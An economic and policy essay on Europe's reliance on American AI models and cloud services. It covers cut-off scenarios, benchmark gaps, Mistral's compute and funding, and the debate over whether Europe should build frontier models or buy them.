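Mensch puts the cost of Europe's digital dependence at more than €260 billion a year. The figure comes from *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study by the French consultancy Asterès for Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy IT. It covers what EU companies spend on cloud services and software from American suppliers. AI models can only have been a small part of that, because OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $4 billion.

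Asterès interviewed the chief information officers of six large companies. It could not use trade statistics, because American technology companies sell to much of the world through Ireland. The companies interviewed spent about 2.2% of their revenue on cloud and software, and 83% of that went to American suppliers. Asterès also estimated that 80% of the value was created in the United States. It scaled these figures up to the EU, which gave €264 billion, and checked the result against the size of the market.

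Six interviews are weak evidence for a Europe-wide figure. The estimate also leaves out households and public authorities, so total European spending could be higher.

People also quote the figure inconsistently. In the study, €264 billion seems to be what remains after the 80% step, which would put total purchases from American suppliers at around €330 billion. But in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026), the record of a French parliamentary hearing, the committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, gives about €265 billion as the total purchases. A witness at another Assemblée hearing said that a third of the €260 billion was for cloud services. That would be about €87 billion, more than Synergy's figure for the entire European cloud market, so the two figures must cover different things.

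Even a precise figure for spending would not measure losses, because a company that lost a service would stop paying for it but would also lose whatever the service helped it earn. The €260 billion figure is much too broad for a cut-off limited to AI models. It is more relevant to a cut-off of cloud services and software, where companies could easily lose more than they spend.

### How far behind the substitutes are

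Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. It introduced the current version of this index on 27 October. The table uses results from that launch (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and November results from the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Mistral*.

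| Model | Country | Weights | Score | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | Closed | 65 | 9 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | United States | Closed | 62 | 17 November |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Not yet released | 46 | 27 October |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | Closed | 36 | 27 October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | Open | 32 | 27 October |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Open | 26 | 22 November |

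The index had a minor update between the October and November dates, and at least one model's score moved by a point, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are clear. Mistral's best model is 39 points behind the best American one, and Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model, scores higher than every model whose weights a European company could download in late October.

*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) calls Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China and a real jump for Mistral. The company's previous model, Medium 3.5, scores 5.

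The gap also varies a lot by task. In a test of scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models use a computer's command line. Large 4 scored 41%.

The gap is hard to express in months because the answer changes so much with the choice of tests. On an older version of the index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 in mid-July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The first American model to reach that level, Fable 5, had come out only five weeks earlier. The best Chinese model was three points behind the leader on the last version before the October change and twelve points behind on the new one. A reader could conclude from the older tests that China was weeks behind, but would probably conclude from the new ones that it was many months behind.

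Large 4's scores show why results from different versions of the index can't be compared directly. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the model scored 38 on the older index, behind open models from four Chinese developers. The drop to 26 on the newer index reflects harder tests, since the weights Mistral released in late October were slightly better than the preview Downing wrote about.

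### If Washington withholds only the newest models

This happened in June, when customers lost Fable 5 but kept Opus 4.8. On the index at the time, Fable 5 scored 60 and Opus 4.8 56. By mid-July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 59. So even if the June directive had stayed in force, a European company willing to change supplier would soon have been only one point worse off.

A company can usually make this kind of switch quickly, because the older model comes from the same provider and works similarly. Often an engineer only has to change the model's name in the software and check that the results are still good enough. A law firm that uses the model to summarise contracts might see no difference, but a software company with a feature that only the new model can support would have to withdraw it or wait.

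The loss would grow faster if the order covered every new American model. The best score on the index rose from 58 on 27 October to 65 on 9 November. A typical customer would lose less than that rise suggests, because Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task at the setting that scored 65, and few companies would pay that for routine work.

In a long freeze, European companies might also lose the models they already use. Developers usually retire old models after a year or two because they need the hardware for new ones. If Europeans could never move to the next model, an American developer would have to keep an outdated one running mainly for them, and might decide that this wasn't worthwhile.

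### What it costs to use old models

Newer models also do the same work for less money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost falls steadily, a company using six-month-old models pays about 3.6 times as much (the square root of 13) for the same result as a company with current ones.

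| Age of the models | Cost compared with current models | What a rival pays for work that costs the company €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days (the June shutdown) | 1.13 times | €88,000 |
| 3 months | 1.9 times | €53,000 |
| 6 months | 3.6 times | €28,000 |
| 12 months | 13 times | €7,700 |

The calculation assumes that prices freeze on the day of the cut-off and that no other supplier catches up. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, because Chinese developers and Mistral would keep releasing models, and an American company could cut the price of its old ones. The table is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The company's bill stays the same throughout, and the company falls behind because its rivals' bills shrink.

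Costs don't fall smoothly either. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the overall score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The cost fell nearly sevenfold in about two months, much faster than Epoch AI's average. But the new Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on a separate coding index, so a company that mainly writes software might have gained less.

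The 13-fold difference applies only to what a company spends on AI. The large companies in the Asterès study spent 2.2% of their revenue on cloud and software combined. Even if all of that had gone on AI, a rival paying a thirteenth as much would save about 2% of revenue. That would hurt a supermarket chain with thin margins much more than a drug company.

The bigger danger is probably that a rival with cheaper AI could use more of it. The rival could have a model check every invoice instead of a sample, or try fifty designs for a part when the European company can afford only four.

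### If all American API access ends

If the US cut off access to its closed models, the chatbots, coding assistants and customer service systems that run on them would stop working, as would features of other software that rely on them. Companies would have three main substitutes: a Chinese model through an API, a Chinese open-weight model on servers in Europe, or Mistral.

In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral also promotes the option of running it on the customer's own machines. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At four bits per weight, it would take up about 525 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of seven Nvidia H100 chips. A single eight-chip server could therefore run it, but a company with thousands of employees using the model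 all day would need more than one.

Most companies would rather rent the model from a hosting firm. Anyone may download Large 4, change it and use it commercially, but a company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, as Maier points out. After a cut-off, Mistral would therefore have a lot of influence over who could host Europe's best model and at what price. Customers who had just lost one powerful supplier might come to depend on another, although they could still turn to the Chinese models.

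They would also get less for their money. Large 4 costs $2.06 per task on the index, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 on its lowest effort setting costs $0.98 and scores 35, nine points more than Large 4. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, and its cost works out at a little under a dollar. Large 4's price per word is low, so companies with short, simple requests might not notice the difference, but those running long automated jobs would pay about twice as much for clearly worse results.

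There seems to be no published case of a large company replacing all its American models at once, so any timetable is guesswork. A chat assistant for staff could switch to another model within days. An automated agent that writes and tests code would take longer, perhaps several weeks, because its instructions and tools are tuned to one model's behavior. A bank that uses a model to help assess loans would have to test and document the replacement before relying on it, which could take months. Thousands of companies would also be competing for the same engineers and chips.

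Companies could fall back on their staff for some of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If other offices are similar, most still have people who know how to do the job. Those people would be slower than the models, and companies that had cut staff because of AI would be in more trouble.

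### If American cloud services end too

A cloud company rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. If the American ones stopped serving Europe, a manufacturer there could lose its email, shared files, customer database and online shop on the same day. It would also lose any open-weight model it ran on an American company's servers, even if the servers were in Frankfurt. Only the services it ran on its own machines or with a non-American provider would keep working.

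Mensch's warning, as reported, was about models and did not go this far, but something similar has happened to one company. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara lost access to its Outlook email and Teams accounts, went to court and moved its email to an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services after about a week.

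One refiner can find a new email provider in days because the provider has spare capacity, but a whole continent could not switch that quickly. European cloud companies have 15% of the market and would need to grow to almost four times their current size to take over even half of the rest. They would have to buy most of the chips for this expansion from American firms such as Nvidia and AMD, whose exports the US government can also restrict.

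Planned migrations give some idea of how long it takes to replace software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein took about six months to move more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to a German one, finishing in 2025. That move involved only one type of software, and the old system kept running during it.

France's Health Data Hub, which gives researchers access to medical records, took much longer. It began on Microsoft's cloud, and in November 2020 the health minister promised to move it within two years. A witness told the Assemblée nationale that the Hub did not choose a new supplier, the French provider Scaleway, until after a tender in 2026, more than five years after the promise. Politics and procurement probably explain much of the delay, so a company facing an emergency would move faster.

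Rising prices also suggest that European companies can't easily leave their cloud and software suppliers. CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) describes a newer Asterès survey of 54 chief information officers, again for Cigref. Their cloud and software costs had risen by an average of 8.7% a year over three years, and by as much as 51% when a contract came up for renewal. Cigref's members have an interest in complaining about prices, and some of the increase may reflect better products, but a customer that could easily leave probably wouldn't accept a 51% increase.

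### Attackers would keep their models

After a cut-off, the security team at a European bank could face attackers with a better model than the bank is allowed to use. Law-abiding companies would follow an export order, but a criminal group can use stolen accounts or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. An intelligence service may have its own models.

The effect is hard to predict, as results from one security test show. In the test, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Maier reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. For this kind of work, a bank would lose little if it had to replace the ordinary versions of the American models with Large 4.

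The bank would lose more if it had been using a version with fewer restrictions, such as Mythos 5.2, because a model can be good at tasks it refuses. Large 4 also gives the bank no advantage over attackers, who can download it too. Mistral has already noticed some misuse for cyberattacks.

European companies would still benefit when American defenders found and fixed flaws in software used in both Europe and the US. But attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was fixed. A strong model speeds that up, so companies would have to install updates quickly. American defenders are also unlikely to check software that a German bank has written for itself, so the bank would have to find the flaws in it with whatever model it still had.

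## Can Europe build frontier models of its own?

Europe already has the chips to train a model with as much compute as Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Mistral's largest known cluster could train such a model in about three months if it did nothing else. But to stay near the frontier, a developer also needs compute for experiments and for serving customers, methods that its rivals keep secret, and far more money than Mistral has raised. Any model Europe trains in the next few years will also depend on American chips.

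### What Mistral has built

Mistral presented Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published its weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The model has about a trillion weights, or parameters, but uses only about 49 billion of them at each step. Mistral divided most of the model into smaller networks called experts, and a routing network picks a few of them to process each fragment of text. The other experts do no calculation at that step, so Large 4 needs about as much computation as a far smaller model, but anyone running it still needs enough memory to hold all of it.

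According to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026), Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres in roughly two months, using 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Hüber's *Mistral Large 4* gives a slightly lower figure of 3,800 chips in about 52 racks. Mistral had used 3,000 of the older H200 chips for Large 3, released in December 2025. A Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast, so the newer cluster had roughly three times the processing power.

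Between the preview and the final release, Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to good results. The model's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral says that the gains are still accelerating. The company has an interest in saying so, but a 13-point rise in three weeks suggests that it had not run out of easy improvements.

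The licence for Mistral Large 4 is stricter than the Apache 2.0 licence for Large 3. Companies that sell network access to AI models need a separate agreement to use Large 4. This applies to companies of any size, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), whereas Moonshot asks for an agreement on Kimi K3 only above $20 million in group revenue. The licence is also unclear about how freely a product's users can write their own prompts before the product counts as hosting. The restriction protects income that Mistral needs for its next model, but makes it harder for European hosting companies to distribute Large 4.

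### Mistral's money and data centres

In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. Samsung led the round, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company.

Some of the money is public. *Mistral: 3 Milliarden für die Souveränität* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the European Commission, Novo Holdings and the bank Santander are among the investors in the Scaleup Europe Fund, one of the round's co-leaders, and that the Swedish firm EQT manages the fund. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) less precisely describes the fund as the Commission's. Luxembourg invested directly, and the French state bank Bpifrance was already a shareholder. Several American investors were also existing shareholders,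 including Nvidia, Mistral's most important supplier.

Mensch told CNBC that Mistral eventually wants to build all the computing capacity it uses. Its largest known cluster is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. In March, Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the cluster, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026). The chips would bring the company's computing capacity there to 44 megawatts. At the time, Mistral was aiming for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027.

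Mistral now wants up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, about 23 times the 44 megawatts at Bruyères. To get there, it would have to more than double its capacity every year. In August, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that almost none of the planned gigawatt existed.

If chips cost as much per megawatt as they did at Bruyères, the chips for a gigawatt would cost about $19 billion, excluding buildings and power connections. That is more than five times what Mistral raised in September, so it is selling the capacity in advance. Customers commit for around five years, with no early exit, and get computing time once the data centres open. The first five customers include ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Neither is strong evidence of ordinary market demand, since ASML is a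 major investor in Mistral and the French government has political reasons to want it to succeed.

Microsoft, also a customer, agreed in July to use part of Mistral's European capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal helps Mistral borrow and build. But Mistral can't train its own models on chips that Microsoft is using, and Microsoft is now helping to fund Europe's effort to become independent of American companies.

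### How much compute one training run takes

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The paper mainly responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for slowing AI development, but the figure also matters for Europe.

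The number of chips this takes is easy to work out:

1. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers often use for training.
2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 40% of their top speed, each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.
3. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for a single chip, or about 2.9 million days.
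4. To finish in 90 days, a developer therefore needs about 32,000 chips.

Mistral has 13,800 chips at Bruyères, which seems to be less than half the number it would need, but the chips are newer and each has a top speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. The table applies the same 40% to four clusters and assumes that each cluster does no other work.

| Cluster | Chips | Days for 10^26 operations | Days for 3 × 10^26 |
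|---|---|---|---|
| The one Mistral used for Large 4 | 3,800 | 305 | 914 |
| Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel | 13,800 | 84 | 252 |
| JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany | about 24,000 (older type) | 121 | 362 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | 12 | 35 |

On these assumptions, Mistral's two months of training for Large 4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of Kaplan's figure. The true number is probably lower, because 40% is hard to reach with a model made up of many experts. It is also hard to reach with 100,000 chips, so the gigafactory would probably need longer than 12 days.

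The last column is there because Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure is more impressive because it includes reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov, who raises the possibility of higher compute use in a comment there, guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. If this informed outsider's guess is right, Mistral would need its whole Bruyères cluster for more than eight months to match Fable 5, which came out in June.

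A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the older chips. At a plausible rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that costs $140 million to $210 million. Mistral could pay for more than fifteen such runs with the money it raised in September. Yet Large 4 is far behind the best American models, so something other than the price of a final training run must be holding Mistral back.

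### What the final run leaves out

Part of the answer is that Anthropic gets more out of each operation. Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, meaning better ways of choosing data, designing the model and training it. Developers mostly keep these methods secret. If Mistral trained a model with 10^26 operations and its current methods, the model would be better than Large 4 but probably not as good as Anthropic's.

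Kaplan's data also show how much a model's abilities depend on what happens after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3, a model trained to reason, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure pretraining on different data, so these comparisons are rough. Still, a European developer could buy enough chips to match its rivals in pretraining and end up with a clearly weaker model.

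Finding good methods also takes compute. Researchers test ideas on small models, then on larger ones, and drop most of them along the way. Some large training runs fail because of a software error or bad data, and the developer has to restart from an earlier saved copy of the model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in the previous year, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for only a small part of this.

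Developers also use models to write training material for other models and to grade their answers. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but these newer methods can now use a lot of compute that official counts often leave out. It isn't clear how much of this compute Kaplan's figure includes.

Developers also need chips to serve their customers. A model uses chips to answer every question, so a popular model leaves fewer for research unless its developer keeps buying more. KIberblick reports that Anthropic signed contracts for up to $517 billion of compute within eleven months. Those contracts run for years and Anthropic may never use all of them, but the total is about 150 times what Mistral raised in its September funding round.

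So it seems Mistral could train one model near the level of most 2026 Claude models in the next year or so, if its methods improve. It would need many times its present compute to release one every few months, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

### What governments are paying for

European governments have announced a lot of computing capacity. The table lists the main programmes.

| Programme | Money | Aim | Progress |
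|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion, public and private (announced February 2025) | Four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | 76 expressions of interest by June 2025; legal basis adopted in January 2026 |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Mainly rules, such as faster permits | At least three times the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years | Announced in April 2025; not yet in force |
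| Germany's compute target | No single budget | Four times as much AI compute by 2030 | JUPITER opened in September 2025; Deutsche Telekom's €1 billion AI data centre in Munich opened in early 2026 |
| French data-centre investments | €109 billion in mostly private pledges (February 2025) | Large sites, including a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris | First part of the campus due in 2028 |
| Franco-German digital sovereignty plans | €12 billion in private pledges (November 2025) | Among other things, AI from Mistral and the software company SAP for public administrations | Framework agreement planned for mid-2026, first uses by 2030 |

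The gigafactories would most help a company train a frontier model, since each would have about seven times as many chips as Bruyères. But the EU would pay for at most 17% of a site's computing equipment. Member states would have to contribute at least as much, and private investors most of the rest. The Commission has postponed opening the competition for sites from the end of 2025 to 2026. Winners would then need time to build the sites, connect them to the grid and get the chips, so large training runs there before 2028 seem unlikely.

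They would also have to share the gigafactory, which is supposed to serve start-ups, researchers and industry, as JUPITER already serves climate scientists and physicists. If ten groups each got a tenth of the machine, none would have as many chips as Mistral has bought for Bruyères. The operators could reserve most of it for one developer for three months, but a public body would find that hard to justify to the other nine.

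Germany's target of fourfold growth in about four years works out to 41% a year. The world's AI compute has recently been at least doubling every year, so Germany could meet its target and still end up with a smaller share of the total than it has now.

Private pledges can fall through. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, had planned a $10 billion site, approximately, at Bosquel in northern France. It then revised its French plans to concentrate on the United States, according to a Bloomberg story that Laurent cites. Fluidstack was also supposed to help equip Bruyères.

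Very little of this public money is for training a model. The EU's best-known effort to train one, OpenEuroLLM, brings together about twenty universities, companies and research centres and has a budget of €37 million. That is less than a third of the lowest estimate above for the cost of a single 10^26 run, and it has to pay the researchers too. OpenEuroLLM also gets time on public supercomputers. It aims to make open models that work well in European languages and may well succeed, but it is not meant to replace Fable.

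### Electricity and staff

France, at least, has electricity to spare for large data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours. France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, enough for ten such sites. Germany has been importing more electricity than it exports, and its industrial users pay high prices. In both countries a new site can wait years for a grid connection, which makes sites that already have one very valuable.

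Europe may find researchers harder to get than power. Franzen reports that Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, has expanded its science team from three researchers to roughly 300. That was enough to train Large 4, a competitive open-weight model. But the leading American companies employ thousands, and they can offer higher pay and more compute per researcher. Some researchers do move the other way. Mistral's founders all worked for American companies before they started it.

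American researchers also get more help from AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If so, a company with a better model does research faster, and a rival can only partly make up for this by hiring. European developers can currently use American models for some of their programming, but they would lose that help if export controls cut off access, as Mensch warns could happen.

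### Would a model trained on Nvidia chips be safe from Washington?

Europe mostly could for the first few years after a cutoff. If the US Commerce Department sent letters forbidding OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to serve Europeans, the ban would not cover Mistral, a French company with its own machines in France. Mistral could keep serving European customers, and those who had downloaded Large 4 could keep running it. As far as anyone outside Nvidia knows, US officials could not stop the chips at Bruyères from working.

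Some of Mistral's customers would be more affected. Large 4 is also available through Microsoft's cloud and an Nvidia service, and Hugging Face, another American company, hosts its weights. A broad enough order could stop all three from offering it. That would inconvenience anyone without a copy, though Mistral could put the files on a European server within hours.

American law could also reach the model itself. Until 19 November, the Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights still formally covered some models trained in Europe. Large 4 would have been exempt because its weights are public and it used far less compute than the threshold, but a larger, closed successor might not have been. Commerce could bring such a rule back and enforce it effectively against a French company by stopping it from buying more chips.

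Europe is most exposed in chips. No European company makes a chip that could replace Nvidia's for training a frontier model, and the main alternatives, from AMD and Google, are also American. Huawei makes AI chips in China, but the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could violate US export controls. A company that relied on them would risk losing its American suppliers, and China might have few chips to export.

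A chip ban would take much longer to hurt than a ban on API access, which could cut a company off in an afternoon, so Europe would have time to negotiate. Chips usually stay useful for about five years, so Mistral could keep serving its customers and train more models on the chips it already had. But its rivals would be buying faster chips every year, and within two or three years a European developer that couldn't buy new ones would probably be too far behind to call its models frontier models.

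Europe has leverage through ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. If Europe stopped exporting and servicing these machines, the global supply of new AI chips would suffer. But ASML makes their light sources in San Diego, so Washington could stop ASML's production. Because each side could do the other great harm, a complete break is less likely, but smaller restrictions are still possible, such as the Diffusion Rule's caps on chips for some EU countries.

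Washington is also less likely to cut off chips than models. A model that finds software flaws can alarm officials within days of its release, as happened in June. A shipment of chips to France doesn't, and Nvidia earns a lot from it. A European model trained on Nvidia chips therefore protects its users fairly well against another order like the June directive, but much less against a long conflict with the United States.

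### How good is the comparison with nuclear power?

Mensch compared building AI to building up civil nuclear power. The comparison is fair in scale, and may even understate what AI requires. France's audit court calculated in 2012 that the country's 58 working reactors had cost €96 billion to build in 2010 prices, which is roughly €125 billion today. Anthropic's reported compute contracts alone come to more than three times as much. Europe would not have to match Anthropic to have a useful model, but €3 billion is small compared with either figure.

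The comparison is weaker on how long the investment lasts. After the oil shock of 1973, the French government decided to build reactors in long, nearly identical series, and within fifteen years it had most of its fleet. Many of those reactors are still running after forty years. A data centre is much quicker to build, but its chips are old after five years and the model may be out of date in one, so a country that wanted to stay at the AI frontier would have to keep paying to replace them.

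An ageing reactor also produces the same electricity as a new one, so a factory owner in Lyon has no reason to care which one supplies the power. But the owner might care a great deal about having only the world's thirtieth-best AI model if competitors abroad can use the best. The nuclear comparison holds up better for routine work such as summarising documents, where the difference between models is small.

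The state also played a different role. Électricité de France, the state-owned utility, had almost all the country's electricity customers and could borrow cheaply because lenders knew the state backed it. It could order dozens of reactors without the risk of losing households to another supplier. Mistral's customers can leave for an American or Chinese model whenever their contracts allow. Its five-year commitments with no early exit are a private attempt to get some of the same certainty. European governments could go further by promising to buy a fixed amount of computing time or AI services for ten years, which would do much more than a single grant to help a developer borrow.

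State backing doesn't guarantee a good result. France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, began supplying electricity in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget. The same utility had built France's earlier reactors quickly, but the country had then built hardly any for years and lost much of its experience, which partly explains the delay and overspending. Mistral has at least been training models continuously since 2023.

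The best argument for Mensch's comparison, which he doesn't seem to have made, is that a country can start with American technology and become independent later, as France did with its nuclear reactors. In 1969 France gave up its own type of reactor, and the French company Framatome then built pressurised water reactors under licence from the American company Westinghouse. By the early 1980s French engineers had changed the design enough to continue without the licence. But Westinghouse taught Framatome how to build the reactors, whereas Nvidia sells Mistral finished chips and has shown no sign that it plans to teach any European company how to design them.

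## Should Europe build frontier models or rely on foreign ones?

Mistral could probably train a good model, but in the autumn of 2026 European executives and politicians argued openly about whether Europe should pay to stay near the frontier. Mensch and Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, wanted Europe to build its own frontier models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Max Junestrand, chief executive of the Swedish legal software company Legora, thought Europe could gain more by using models built elsewhere. Other writers proposed options in between, such as bargaining with American companies or keeping a laboratory in reserve.

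### The case for building

Mensch set out his case on 15 October in a LinkedIn essay called "Build or surrender". Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, quotes him as calling it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China. He wrote that this would lock Europe into "a regime of economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations". Plenty of colonies had it worse, but the argument underneath is serious. As KIberblick summarises it, it has four steps:

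1. Europe made the same mistake with the internet. It built applications and left the platforms to others, and its businesses now pay American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year.
2. AI could be worse. The internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns, whereas a closed model has an owner who can raise the price, forbid certain uses or withdraw a version.
3. Other people's open-weight models solve only part of the problem. Users can run and inspect them, but they have no say in what the developer releases next, when, or under which licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence."
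4. A state must be able to inspect and adapt the systems it uses, and must know that it will still have them tomorrow.

The best reply to the first two steps is that customers can change models more easily than they can change cloud providers. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that Ecosia, a German search engine, replaced Mistral's models with the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and that its costs fell by half. A model's owner has little power over customers who can switch this easily. Mensch could answer that Ecosia was able to switch only because Chinese developers had published their weights, and that a search engine can use models much weaker than the best.

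The fourth step is the hardest to dismiss, because it would hold even if foreign models were free. But it applies to a fairly small group of users. A defence ministry or a grid operator may need a model that nobody can withdraw, while an advertising agency can take the risk. That model only has to be good enough for the job, which doesn't always require a frontier model. Cyber defence may require something close to one, since attackers could be using the best model available.

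Mensch had already told a French parliamentary inquiry on 12 May that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe keeps a meaningful share of the value AI creates, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. He said cloud companies earn low margins on storage and basic computing and much higher ones on turning electricity into the output of AI models. A company that controls the more profitable part, he argued, can expand into the rest. He concluded that Europe should start with AI and work down, instead of trying to rebuild a cloud industry from storage and basic computing up.

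That is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't explain why Europe has two years rather than four. If Mensch is right about the date, the EU's gigafactories will probably come too late. His two years end in May 2028, and large training runs at the gigafactories seem unlikely before that year.

Kutylowski told Politico that Europe needs "the whole value chain of AI", and gave software engineering as an example. Companies now spend part of their software engineering budgets on models instead of engineers' salaries, and without European models that money goes to the United States. Mensch predicts a "big trade balance problem".

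But imports can also make the buyer richer. Suppose a company in Munich spends €20,000 on an American model to do work that used to cost €100,000 in salaries. Germany sends €20,000 abroad, but the company saves €80,000, which it can invest or pass on to customers. The engineers who did that work lose income unless they find other work. If only one supplier could do the job, it might charge €90,000 and keep most of the gain. So Kutylowski's argument, like Mensch's point about owners setting the terms, is much stronger if few companies can offer a good model.

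### The case for buying and applying

In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen said that Europeans do not need to develop frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when the official line was that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promises initiatives for industries where Europe has the data: health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

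The Brussels think tank Bruegel makes an economic argument for this policy. Computing gets more efficient very quickly and developers can't stop others from copying what their models do, so Bruegel sees little sense in obsessing over "a race nobody can dominate for long". Europe could instead work on turning AI adoption into productivity gains, which the United States has not yet managed. European companies could adapt models with small, specific datasets from their own businesses.

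Junestrand is blunter, and in September called a competitive European frontier lab wishful thinking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*). He treats models as an input and thinks the value lies in what companies build with them. His own company, Legora, is a fair example. It runs entirely on models it buys from American labs, yet it has more lawyers than software engineers, and its daily users spend over two hours a day in the product (Junestrand, 2026, *We just raised another $550 million*). Much of what law firms pay for is presumably Legora's knowledge of legal work.

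Investors valued Legora, which sells software to lawyers, at $8.8 billion in October, according to Tech.eu's *Legora’s valuation leaps to $8.8BN as raises $550M* (2026). That is under 1% of Anthropic's valuation at the time of the June shutdown. The comparison slightly overstates the model makers' advantage, because there are thousands of application companies and only a handful of frontier labs. Still, investors don't seem to expect models to become a cheap commodity soon.

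If latecomers can catch up cheaply, as Bruegel argues, Europe can too, and building is less hopeless than Junestrand thinks. Some of the catching up reportedly depends on distillation, which a cut-off would make harder for Europeans.

If von der Leyen's policy of applying AI everywhere succeeds, a cut-off in 2030 would do far more damage than the one in June 2026 did. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in September that within a few years AI would inspect goods at the border, choose which tax returns to audit, dispatch trains and settle bank payments, according to Huxiu.

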